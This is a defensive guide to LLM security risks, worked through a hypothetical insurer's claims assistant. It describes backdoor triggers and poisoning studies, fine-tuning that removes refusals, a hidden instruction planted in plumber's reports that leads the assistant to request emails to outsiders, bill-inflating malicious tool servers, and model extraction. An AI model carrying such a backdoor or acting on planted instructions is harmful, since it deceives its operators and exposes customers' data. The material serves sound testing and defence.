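A signature could have exposed the malicious files, depending on where LiteLLM kept the signing key. Early evidence suggests that the attackers skipped the official build process and uploaded their files straight to PyPI, while the public source code stayed clean. Those files would have had no valid signature if only the build process could sign releases, but the attackers could have signed them if they had stolen the key along with the other credentials. LiteLLM now signs its container images and recommends taking the public key from a specific revision of its source code, because nobody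 can alter that revision without changing its identifier.

The insurer's network settings would have stopped malware inside the claims assistant from sending credentials to the attackers' domain. But developers install packages on laptops and build servers first, and those machines usually have internet access and often hold more powerful credentials than the assistant does. The insurer should therefore restrict their outbound traffic too.

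### Hidden triggers and lost refusals

Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05:2026) is harder to find than the LiteLLM malware. The malware was ordinary code, which an expert can read and recognise as malicious, but nobody can read a poisoned model's billions of weights like a program.

Models are pre-trained on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web, and then fine-tuned on a smaller set of examples. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defined data poisoning as tampering with pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data. According to Respan, the 2026 entry covers any point at which data is collected, transformed, retrieved or reused, as well as the distribution of models. It therefore includes documents planted in a search index, although these leave the model unchanged.

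A poisoned model may have a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose a fraud ring publishes the adapter for sorting letters. It works very well, but marks any letter containing a certain odd phrase as "urgent, no fraud check needed". The insurer tests it on 10,000 old letters and finds nothing wrong, because none of them contains the phrase.

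Searching for the trigger is rarely practical. There are nearly 12 million possibilities for a random five-letter string alone, and the trigger could just as well be a normal sentence or a date. Checking live results by hand isn't much better. If 20 of 100,000 letters contain the trigger and staff recheck a random 1% of all letters, they have about an 18% chance of seeing any of the 20.

The 2026 entry also covers fine-tuning that removes a model's safety behaviour, such as its refusal to help with crimes. Removing it takes very little data. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with many requests it had previously refused. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could unintentionally weaken refusals.

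Customers can easily miss this because they normally test a fine-tuned model on the job it was tuned for. The letter sorter might score 96% at sorting letters whether or not it would still refuse to write a threatening one. Running the same refusal tests before and after fine-tuning will catch a general loss of refusals, but not a model that refuses as usual until it reads a trigger.

### The study of 250 poisoned documents

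*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of a model's training data to poison the model. Under that assumption, larger models are safer because they train on more text. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, calls its pre-training poisoning experiments the largest to date.

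The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smallest sizes. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by a short trigger and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish after reading the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

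They measured the attack's success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output, a measure of how unpredictable text is. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was over 200 by the end of training at every model size, even though the largest models had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

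For the largest model, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1%, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length, far more than one person could easily plant. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the poisoned documents being a smaller share of the training data.

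A second experiment used an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and a trigger that made it switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

The fine-tuning results are more relevant to the insurer. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the attack's success. The model still refused when the trigger was absent or slightly different, and it did about as well as an unpoisoned one on standard benchmarks. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

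Therefore, if the insurer fine-tuned its letter sorter on past letters, it couldn't rely on thousands of honest letters to outweigh the bad ones. It would do better to limit how many examples can come from any one sender and record which letters it used, so that it can retrain without any that prove to be bad. It should take the same care with contractors who prepare training data, whom Souly and colleagues mention as a possible route for attackers.

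The study has several limits, most of which the paper acknowledges:

- **Later training.** The pre-trained models did not go through the usual fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety, which might remove the backdoor. Earlier studies of this question were inconclusive.
- **Simple behaviour.** Gibberish and a change of language are easy to measure and probably easy to learn. A backdoor that made an agent steal files only in certain circumstances might need more examples.
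- **Size.** Thirteen billion weights is small for a current commercial model, and a pattern that holds over a twentyfold range may not hold much further.
- **Access.** The researchers put the documents directly into the training set. A real attacker has to get them onto websites that a developer collects, and past the developer's filters.

The paper gives developers good reason to stop treating a tiny share of bad data as harmless, and a model's size alone is no longer much reassurance. But the paper doesn't show that 250 web pages can take over a commercial chatbot.

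### What the providers' catalogues check

The cloud providers offer catalogues of models from many publishers, and their scans mostly look for malware, known software flaws and signs of tampering.

Google gave the most detail in its 2025 documentation for Model Garden, its model catalogue. It scanned the containers it supplied for vulnerabilities and checked the model files of featured partners for authenticity. For models from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them, Google relied on that site's own scans for malware, pickle files and exposed passwords. It blocked models that those scans marked as unsafe. Customers could still deploy models marked as suspicious, but Google advised them to review these first.

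Microsoft said in March 2025 that it scanned the most prominent models in its catalogue for malware, known vulnerabilities, backdoors and tampering before release, and showed on a model's page whether it had done so. Customers who pick an obscure model can't assume that it received the same attention. AWS limits one risk by having customers who import their own models into Bedrock supply the weights as safetensors, which leaves no pickle file to load. It also offers scanning for known flaws in container images, but that doesn't examine what a model has learned.

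All three providers offer a registry, which is a customer's private store of model versions. It can record that someone approved version 3 of the letter sorter, but the customer decides what the approver must check. The insurer could require a hash, a bill of materials, the original publisher's signature and test results from before and after fine-tuning.

The provider of a managed model handles the files, so the insurer never receives the weights and can't hash them. The insurer can still choose a fixed model version where the service offers one, and repeat its own tests when the version changes.

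The insurer should also decide how much depends on the letter sorter's label. If "urgent" only moves a letter up the queue for a claims handler to read, someone who knows the secret phrase gets a faster reply. If the label also skips the fraud check, the phrase could be worth thousands of pounds each time.

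## Limiting cost and computation

The letter sorter runs on rented servers that cost about the same regardless of how many letters arrive. But the insurer pays for every token the claims assistant's managed model reads or writes, so anyone who can make the assistant use more tokens can raise the insurer's bill.

OWASP calls this risk Unbounded Consumption (LLM06:2026). Earlier editions focused on denial of service, or overloading a system until it stops serving its users. Invicti reports that the 2026 entry focuses on how an attacker can trigger expensive computation while spending almost nothing. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* calls deliberately running up a pay-per-use bill "denial of wallet", though a programming mistake can have the same effect.

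### What one request can cost

Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance*. A request with 100,000 input tokens and 30,000 output tokens therefore costs

100,000 × $4/1,000,000 + 30,000 × $20/1,000,000 = $0.40 + $0.60 = $1.

The same numbers of tokens would cost $2.50 with GPT-6 Astra, which charges $10 and $50.

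If the insurer limits the assistant to 60 requests a minute, the limit still allows 86,400 requests a day, which would cost $86,400 at $1 each. The question about the flooded kitchen would cost about 13 cents in total if each of its three model calls read 8,000 tokens and wrote 500. A request limit counts one of these small calls the same as a $1 call, which is why HackerDNA says that such limits alone don't solve the problem.

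Reasoning makes the difference larger because many models work through a problem in text before they answer, and providers generally charge for that text as output. Developers can lower the reasoning effort in Opus 5.5 but can't turn reasoning off, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). A policyholder who types a 50-word logic puzzle might therefore trigger 30,000 tokens of reasoning, costing the insurer 60 cents. Diario TI's *Anthropic reduce el costo de Claude Opus 5.5 para sesiones largas* lists the model's limits as a million tokens of context and 128,000 tokens of output, so a single call could cost up to $6.56.

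### Loops, retries and hostile tools

An agent usually sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step, including all earlier tool results. If the first call contains c tokens and each step adds a tokens, then n calls read a total of

n × c + a × n(n − 1)/2.

With c = 10,000 and a = 2,000, ten calls read 190,000 tokens and cost $0.76. If a bug keeps the agent running for 100 calls, they read 10.9 million tokens and cost $43.60, which is 57 times as much for ten times as many calls.

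Caching reduces this cost a lot. The provider stores the part of the input that hasn't changed and charges less to read it again, at $0.20 per million tokens for Opus 5.5. With perfect caching, the 100 calls would cost about $3, plus any charge for storing the text. But a cache normally works only up to the first change in the input, so a programmer who puts the current time at the top of the prompt could lose nearly all the saving.

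Retries also multiply across layers. If the orchestration code, a gateway and a tool's own library each try a failing operation three times, one request can cause 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 attempts. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that a single request can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations, including queries to outside services and new cloud workloads. The insurer pays for many of those separately, so the model bill may show only part of the cost.

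An outside tool can deliberately lead an agent through a long series of tool calls. *A Malicious MCP Server Can Inflate Your API Bill 658x* (Dumbris, 2026) describes an experiment from the research paper *Beyond Max Tokens* in which a malicious MCP server did this to agents that still completed the task. The worst case cost 658 times as much as normal, and standard defences missed the attack 97% of the time.

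The likely bill is less alarming than the multiplier. Dumbris illustrates the multiplier with a session whose cost rises from $0.10 to $65.80. But *Token Amplification* (2026), a post on tianpan.co, a personal engineering blog, reports that these experiments used a little over 60,000 tokens per query, which would cost about $1.20 on Opus 5.5 even if all of them were output. A multiplier of 658 is easier to reach when a normal query uses very few tokens. The post also reports that other users' requests slowed by about half during an attack, which matters more to an insurer that hosts its own model.

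### Budgets, step limits and automatic stops

Cohen recommends budgets for each user and session, limits on agent steps and tool calls, timeouts, limits on simultaneous work, and circuit breakers, which stop a process automatically when its behaviour becomes abnormal. The table lists suggested settings for the claims assistant, but the numbers are invented and would need testing.

| Limit | Possible setting | What an attacker could still do |
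|---|---|---|
| Size of a model call | 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, including reasoning | Cause many calls |
| Steps per question | 8 model calls and 5 tool calls | Ask many questions |
| Session budget | $1 | Start another session |
| Customer budget | $3 a day | Use several accounts |
| Timeout | 60 seconds per question | Ask questions that are quick but expensive |
| Concurrency | 2 questions at a time per customer | Keep asking all day |
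| Circuit breaker | Stop a tool after five failures in a row; stop the assistant at $1,000 a day | Trigger the stop deliberately |

The first two limits cap the model charges for a single question at $0.96. An honest customer could still ask roughly 23 ordinary questions a day.

A limit that is too tight also wastes money. If the model reaches its output limit while it is still reasoning, the insurer pays for the reasoning and the policyholder gets no answer. A timeout may save less than expected, because the model can keep generating text, and the provider can keep charging for it, after the orchestration code stops waiting. The code should cancel the call where the service allows it.

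The code has to check a budget before each call, when it doesn't yet know how long the answer will be. It can set aside the highest possible cost and correct the figure afterwards:

```
highest = input_tokens × input_price + output_limit × output_price
IF spent + reserved + highest > budget
    refuse the call
reserve highest
call the model
replace the reservation with the actual cost
```

Without the reservation, 50 simultaneous calls could all pass the budget check when only $1 is left. The check and the reservation must also happen as one indivisible step, or two calls could still pass the check before either reservation is made.

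The daily stop limits the insurer's spending, but it also lets an attacker shut the assistant down by using up the budget. If ordinary use costs $250 a day, the attacker has to run up another $750, which takes 250 accounts at $3 each. That is difficult when every account belongs to a real policyholder, but easy on a public chat page where anyone can start a new session. OWASP recommends designing systems to keep working partially under heavy load. When the budget runs low, the claims assistant could show a claim's status straight from the database, without calling the model, and give a telephone number for everything else.

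The insurer would also have to revise its limits as agents change. According to Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, reported by Diario TI, the context processed per request grew by a factor of 2.6 between March and September 2026, while model calls per instruction rose by more than 40%. Together, that would be roughly 3.6 times as much input per instruction, so a budget that was generous in March might interrupt normal work by September. Anthropic gave no sample size, and a coding agent uses a model much more heavily than a claims assistant does.

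### Quotas and billing alerts

The cloud providers enforce quotas, which block calls above a certain rate. Customers can also set budgets, but an ordinary budget only compares spending with a target and sends a message. The table is based on the providers' 2025 documentation. Quotas in particular change often and differ between models.

| Provider | What the model service refuses | What a budget does |
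|---|---|---|
| AWS (Bedrock) | Calls above the account's tokens-per-minute quota for a model in a region; many models also have a requests-per-minute quota | Sends alerts; the customer can add an action that denies further model calls |
| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | Calls above the tokens per minute that the customer has assigned to a deployment | Sends alerts, but doesn't stop any use by itself |
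| Google Cloud (Vertex AI) | For newer Gemini models, calls that exceed the capacity available to customers at that moment, with no fixed quota per project | Sends alerts, but doesn't cap spending; the customer can write a program that disconnects billing |

All three providers' budget alerts rely on billing data, so they arrive after the customer has spent the money. AWS usually updated its budget information every 8 to 12 hours, and Microsoft checked budgets once a day. An attack that costs $60 a minute would cost $28,800 during an eight-hour delay. An automatic action attached to the budget has the same delay. Google's option of disconnecting billing also stops everything else in the project, which could include the insurer's website.

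The services report token counts within minutes, so an alarm based on token counts is much faster than one based on the bill. The insurer can limit individual users' token usage with its own code or a gateway. Microsoft's API Management, for example, can enforce a token limit for each user or application.

A quota does limit spending, though the limit is often high. Suppose the insurer has a quota of two million tokens a minute for Opus 5.5. If output counted the same as input, an attacker could use the whole quota for output and spend $40 a minute, or $57,600 a day. In 2025, Bedrock counted each output token from recent Claude models as five tokens. Under that rule, the most anyone could spend is $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day, because output also costs five times as much as input. An insurer that needs fewer tokens should request a smaller quota.

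### Stolen access to models

In LLMjacking, criminals steal credentials and use the victim's account to run models, or sell that access to others. TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers* describes the campaign for which the security company Sysdig coined the name. The attackers broke in through a known flaw in Laravel, a framework for web applications, and searched for AWS credentials that gave access to models. Business Standard (2026) explains that the thief wants the victim's access to an AI provider and may have no interest in the victim's data.

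Someone with stolen credentials can call the model service directly, bypassing the token budgets in the orchestration code. Only limits on the cloud account still work, such as quotas, permissions and the rule that accepts calls only through a private endpoint. The insurer's temporary credentials also help, since a stolen copy soon expires.

The best-known cost figure is more than $46,000 a day, which Red Sky Alliance gives for a model of the Claude 2 generation. It goes back to a calculation by Sysdig in 2024, which assumed that a thief used the full quota of 500,000 tokens a minute in four AWS regions, at an average of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens:

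500 × $0.016 × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080.

The figure is therefore an upper limit for one model at the prices of the time. tianpan.co says that Bedrock customers have reported daily spikes above $46,000, but this is probably Sysdig's estimate retold, because the two numbers are so close. Each region adds its own quota to the total, so the insurer should also block models in regions it doesn't use.

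Other figures vary in quality:

- Truesec, a security company, puts the possible cost of an attack at more than $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, which is also an old model.
- tianpan.co reports that a Gemini API key leaked in March 2026 and produced an $82,000 bill in 48 hours. That is about $28 a minute, which is quite possible at current prices, but a blog is thin evidence for it.
- The security company CrowdStrike found that techniques for gaining access to AI models made up 16% of the techniques it observed from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, according to Business Standard. This shows that attackers want such access. It isn't the share of companies that suffered LLMjacking.

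Truesec mentions one operation with almost 33,000 internet addresses running software that distributed and resold access to AI accounts. According to Red Sky Alliance, thieves start using an exposed credential within minutes, long before a daily budget alert would arrive.

The most detailed public case is a lawsuit Microsoft filed in December 2024 against ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft alleged that they had taken API keys from paying Azure OpenAI customers and built a service that let others generate images with those customers' accounts, using software designed to get around Microsoft's content filters. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said the network's users had made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

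Microsoft's announcements focused on the images and gave no total for the stolen usage. For a victim, the images may be a worse problem than the stolen usage. If a thief produced such images with the insurer's key, the provider's records would at first point to the insurer, and the provider might suspend the account that the claims assistant needs.

### Copying a model through its answers

OWASP's 2025 entry on Unbounded Consumption also covers copying a model. OWASP reasons that copying, like the other attacks, depends on an application answering a great many queries without control. The grouping is debatable, since someone can pay for every query and copy the model without harming the service. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of the AI Exchange, lists model exfiltration and resource exhaustion as separate threats.

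The usual method is to collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them. In 2023, Stanford researchers used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples for less than $500, and fine-tuned a small Meta model on them to create Alpaca. In the researchers' preliminary tests, Alpaca followed instructions about as well as the OpenAI model. But it had learned the OpenAI model's style much better than its knowledge, and it often made things up.

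Another method recovers part of the model itself. At each step, a language model computes a list h of d numbers and multiplies it by a table of weights W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = W × h.

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but every list of scores depends on only d numbers. Someone who collects more than d complete lists can therefore work out d, and then reconstruct W up to a change of coordinates. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used this method to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. They relied on API features that reveal token probabilities and let customers adjust them. They did not recover the other layers, so they couldn't run a copy of either model. OWASP cites the paper and advises services to restrict both features. Those restrictions block this attack, but they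 don't stop someone from imitating a model using only its ordinary answers.

Rate limits can slow imitation. At 60 requests a minute, collecting 52,000 answers takes about 14 hours. With a limit of 50 answers per customer per day, it would take almost three years with one account, but only 10 or 11 days with 100 accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might easily reach. Detecting such a campaign therefore requires comparing accounts, for example by looking for similar questions or shared payment details across many of them.

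In Opus 5.5, Anthropic has since added a safeguard called preserved thinking, which prevents API users from editing Claude's earlier context. Help Net Security reports that it is supposed to make large-scale copying harder and applies to API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. OWASP also suggests watermarks, which can help an owner show that someone used a model's output but don't stop the copying.

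The model behind the claims assistant belongs to the model's developer, so the insurer would lose little if someone copied it. But someone training a copy could use the chat page to collect the model's answers at the insurer's expense. At 500 input and 300 output tokens each, 52,000 answers would cost the insurer about $416. The provider would see the queries coming from the insurer's account, and many providers' terms forbid using their models to train competing ones. A $3 daily budget for each customer would make the chat page poorly suited to collecting answers, as would limiting the assistant to questions about insurance.

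## Testing, logging and responding to incidents

A $3 daily budget only helps if the code refuses the call that would exceed it, and the insurer can't be sure it does without testing it. The Top 10 lists risks to test for but doesn't give a test procedure. Respan points to two other OWASP documents for that. The AI Testing Guide provides test methods and checklists for a system's whole life, and covers reliability, fairness and privacy as well as security. The GenAI Red Teaming Guide divides attack testing into four phases: model evaluation, implementation, system and runtime. The insurer might attack the model alone, then the model with its instructions and filters, then the whole assistant with its tools, and finally the assistant in daily use, including the staff who approve its emails.

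OWASP's *AI security testing*, part of the AI Exchange, advises listing an agent's tools, data sources and trust boundaries before testing it. It also counts anything that persists between sessions as part of the attack surface. A tester could plant an instruction, let the assistant save a note about it, and check whether the note affects a new session.

### Turning the ten entries into tests

Respan recommends naming the feature that makes each entry reachable and then working out what access the test needs. For the claims assistant and the letter sorter, that could look like this:

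| 2026 entry | Feature that makes it reachable | Access the tester needs | Example test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Letters and reports in the index | A test claim that accepts documents | Hide an instruction in a report, then ask ordinary questions |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Claim records and logs | Two customer accounts and the logs | Enter a made-up account number and search every log for it |
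| LLM03 Excessive Agency | Email and database tools | Control of the model's reply | Request an email to a stranger |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | Libraries and the sorter's model | The build system | Swap in a file with the wrong hash |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | The sorter's training letters | The training process | Submit more examples from one sender than the limit allows |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Pay-per-token model calls | An account with a small budget | Ask 50 questions at once |
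| LLM07 Misinformation | Answers about claims | Test claims with known facts | Compare the answers with the database |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Instructions and tool descriptions | A copy of the full prompt | Search it for keys and permission rules |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Document search | Two customer accounts | Search for the other customer's name and compare result counts |
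| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Chat page and emails | Control of the model's reply | Return HTML and image links in small pieces |

In two of these tests, the tester must control the model's reply. The insurer can replace the model with a small program that returns whatever the tester wrote, such as a request to email a claim file to an outsider. This approach follows OWASP's assumption that an attack will eventually fool the model. The tests use no model tokens and give the same result every time, so they can run whenever a programmer changes the code.

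Testing the Supply Chain and the Data and Model Poisoning entries requires access to the build and training systems, as Respan points out. If an outside firm has only customer accounts and reports "no issues found", a manager may assume that someone has checked the letter sorter's adapter. The firm should mark both entries as untested in its report.

It should also give the edition year and the name of each entry, because numbers are easy to get wrong. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* misnumbers every entry from LLM04 to LLM10 in its table of the new list.

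### What 300 failed attacks show

Suppose testers send the assistant 300 reports with hidden instructions and none of them works. If each attempt independently succeeded with probability p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%.

If no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives an approximate upper limit on the success rate. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success. One success in 300 attempts would raise the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

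An upper limit of 1% on the attack success rate does not rule out successful attacks. If the true rate were 0.2%, the single-attempt figure that Anthropic reported for Opus 5, a test of 300 attempts would find nothing 55% of the time. An application that receives 1,000 hostile documents a year could pass the test and still have up to about ten successful attacks in that year.

The 300 attempts may also be less independent than they look. If the testers sent ten texts 30 times each, they may have made the equivalent of only about ten independent attempts, and the upper limit would then be 26%.

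The result is least informative about an attacker who adapts. The calculation assumes that future attacks come from the same source as the test attacks, but an adaptive attacker looks for something the testers missed. If one wording in 1,000 always works, a random sample of 300 would miss it 74% of the time. The success rate for random wordings is only 0.1%, well within the limit, but an attacker who finds the wording that works can use it on every claim.

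To learn about such attackers, the insurer should count campaigns instead of attempts. It could give a tester two days to steal one planted file, revising the attack after each reply. If 20 such campaigns all failed, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 14% per campaign. That is higher than 1%, and the testing takes 40 days of work, but the result comes closer to measuring the real threat. It still applies only to attackers with similar skill, time and knowledge.

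The recipient rule needs a different kind of test, because it always produces the same result for the same input. Testers should look for inputs the programmers forgot, such as two addresses in one field, a blind copy to a third person, or a claim with no email address on record.

### What to log

When an attack does get through, the insurer has to reconstruct what the assistant read and did. A log entry for one refused email might contain:

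```
request:    7f3a, 14:02:11
identities: customer c-81920, workload claims-assistant
model:      fixed version 3
prompt:     stored separately, deleted after 30 days
documents:  policy-12 (passage 4), report-5531 (passage 2)
memory:     read note-77, wrote nothing
tool call:  send_email, recipient not on claim record
decision:   refused by rule email-3
tokens:     8,140 in, 512 out; $0.04
```

The document identifiers are the most useful part of the log after an injection, because the insurer can use them to find every other conversation that the same report reached. Both identities matter too, since the workload identity is the same for every customer. Refused calls deserve as much attention as successful ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggested in December 2025 that failed tool calls may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack.

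Logging full prompts creates a privacy risk, because the prompts copy text from the claim files. Logging only document identifiers avoids this copying, but an identifier is useful only while the original document exists. If staff delete report-5531 at a claimant's request, nobody can check later what it said. The insurer could require a second person's approval to open a stored prompt. When an alert occurs, it could also copy the relevant prompts to an incident file before they are deleted at the 30-day limit.

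Replacing bank details with a hash offers little protection. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash them all quickly and look for the match. It is better to leave the number out.

The cloud platforms record less by default than customers may expect. The table follows the providers' 2025 documentation.

| Service | Recorded automatically | Recorded only if the customer arranges it |
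|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Which identity called which model and when, for 90 days | Prompts and responses; calls to Bedrock's own agents and document search |
| Azure OpenAI | Changes to resources, for 90 days; usage totals | Logs of individual requests; prompts and responses |
| Vertex AI | Administrative changes, for 400 days | Logs of individual model calls; prompts and responses |

These defaults can record that the claims assistant called a model at 14:02, but not that it had just read the plumber's report. The insurer's own code has to log the retrieved passages and the recipient rule's decisions. The code should send these logs to a separate cloud account, where the assistant's role can add entries but not change or delete them.

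### From alert to regression test

Suppose that on a Tuesday at 14:02 the recipient rule refuses an email. This could be a policyholder who wants a copy sent to a relative. At 14:20 the rule refuses an email to the same address in another customer's session, which triggers an alert. The response could go like this:

1. **Confirm the attack.** The log shows that each session had just read a plumber's report. An engineer opens the reports in a viewer that displays all text in black and finds the same hidden paragraph in both.
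2. **Contain it.** The insurer switches off the email tool and saves copies of both reports as evidence before removing them from the index. Until it knows how many reports are affected, the assistant may search only the policy wordings.
3. **Revoke credentials.** The insurer ends the affected sessions and cancels the tokens with which the assistant acted for those customers. It also blocks the temporary credentials already issued to the assistant. On AWS, an administrator can do this with a policy that denies requests from sessions started before a given time. The program then fetches new credentials. If an attacker had been running code inside the program, the insurer would have to replace the program first.
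4. **Find everyone affected.** A search finds the paragraph in reports on nine claims, which the assistant read in 41 sessions. In three of them the model requested the email, and the rule refused each time. In two others, the assistant told the policyholder to phone a number from the hidden paragraph. Staff call both customers that afternoon.
5. **Clean the memory.** The assistant saved notes in 12 of the 41 sessions. Searching the notes for the paragraph isn't enough, because the model may have rephrased it. The insurer restores each customer's notes to the last version from before the assistant read the report, and staff re-enter any genuine changes. They also check later sessions that read the bad notes, and delete the reports' embeddings and any cached answers.
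6. **Fix the cause.** The indexing program had discarded the text colour. The insurer changes it to hold back any document with text that a human reader couldn't see.
7. **Add regression tests.** These repeat the attack after later changes, to check that an old weakness hasn't returned.

The insurer needs two regression tests. The first sends the model's three email requests straight to the orchestration code, which must refuse all of them. The second bypasses the new indexing check and gives the hidden paragraph to the real model. It needs many runs because the attack influenced the model in only five of 41 sessions, or about 12%. If nothing had changed, ten runs would all be clean 27% of the time, and it takes 24 runs to bring that chance below 5%. The insurer should repeat the second test with reworded paragraphs and whenever the model version changes.

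### Framework mappings and the crosswalk

An insurer may already report to auditors under other security frameworks, and OWASP supplies mappings so that the insurer doesn't have to start again. SC Media says the 2026 edition maps its ten risks to nine outside frameworks. Cyber Security News names eight, and the table applies these to Prompt Injection (LLM01:2026).

| Framework | What it contains | Closest match |
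|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Risks of agents | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack |
| OWASP GenAI Data Security 2026 (DSGAI) | Risks to data | Leaks of sensitive data, a common result of an injection |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacks on AI systems | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection; AML.T0043, Craft Adversarial Data |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Attacks on computer systems generally | T1048, Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol, for theft by email |
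| MITRE CWE | Software weaknesses | CWE-1427, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Tasks for managing AI risk | MEASURE 2.7: evaluate and document security and resilience |
| NIST AI 600-1 | The same framework applied to generative AI | MS-2.7-007: red-team against attacks such as prompt injection |
| CSA AI Controls Matrix | Controls for AI on cloud platforms | Input checks, under Application and Interface Security |

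The two ATLAS techniques match those in jinnu92's unofficial guide, *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, which is older than the 2026 edition. The other matches are based on the frameworks' own contents, and OWASP's appendix may make different choices. The kind of match also differs by row. ATLAS describes the attack, CWE the weakness behind it, ATT&CK a theft that may follow, and NIST work that the organisation should do.

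On September 1, 2026, OWASP released a much larger set of mappings, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act. PkgStats' *GenAI Security Crosswalk* describes what seems to be an earlier version, with three lists and 20 frameworks. Developers could install that version as a software package, and compliance staff could use it to score their coverage and export a report of the gaps.

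Such a score helps find subjects that nobody has considered, but it doesn't measure security. A mapping shows only that two documents deal with related subjects, not that the insurer has put a control in place, that the control works or that it is enough. The insurer could meet MEASURE 2.7 by carefully documenting a test that the assistant failed. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, a list of mappings submitted by others, states that listing a mapping doesn't imply that NIST endorses it or that either document fully covers the other.

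### Which legal duties apply

The reporting requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect on September 11, 2026. Constantin writes that manufacturers now have 24 hours to warn their national response team about an actively exploited vulnerability and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The rest of the Act applies from December 11, 2027.

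These duties fall on companies that make products, and Constantin stresses that they don't govern how a company deploys an agent. The claims assistant is a service on the insurer's own website, so the Act would not normally cover it. The Act could cover a phone app that includes the assistant, because it applies to software supplied in the course of business in the EU, even free of charge, and to remote processing that the software depends on. If an attack exploited a flaw in a product the insurer had bought, the manufacturer would have to report it.

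The EU AI Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk uses. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the start of these rules to December 2, 2027, for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The list includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but not explaining a decision about a flooded kitchen. An insurer that used AI to price health policies in the EU would therefore have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

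The Act also requires chatbots to make clear that people are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. That duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026, and the European Commission's original proposal for the amendment wouldn't have delayed it. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which don't apply to an insurer that only calls such a model.

Data protection law applies to the claims assistant most directly, because it covers any organisation that decides how to use personal data, with or without AI. Under the UK's version of the GDPR, the insurer must report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If Tuesday's attack had leaked one claim file and the insurer had learned of it at 14:20 that day, the deadline would be 14:20 on Friday. The EU's GDPR set the same deadline, and in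 November 2025 the Commission proposed extending it to 96 hours.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial companies, also applies to insurers established in the EU, unless they are very small. An insurer must send a first report on a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Two misled customers would probably not count as a major incident, but a leak of thousands of claim files could.

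Guidance from national cyber agencies is voluntary. In 2023, the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, published guidelines for secure AI development with agencies from more than a dozen other countries. The guidelines are mainly for organisations that provide AI systems, including those that call someone else's model through an API, so the insurer is part of the intended audience. In its December 2025 advice on prompt injection, the NCSC warns that a system that can't tolerate the risk left after all safeguards may not be a good use for a language model.
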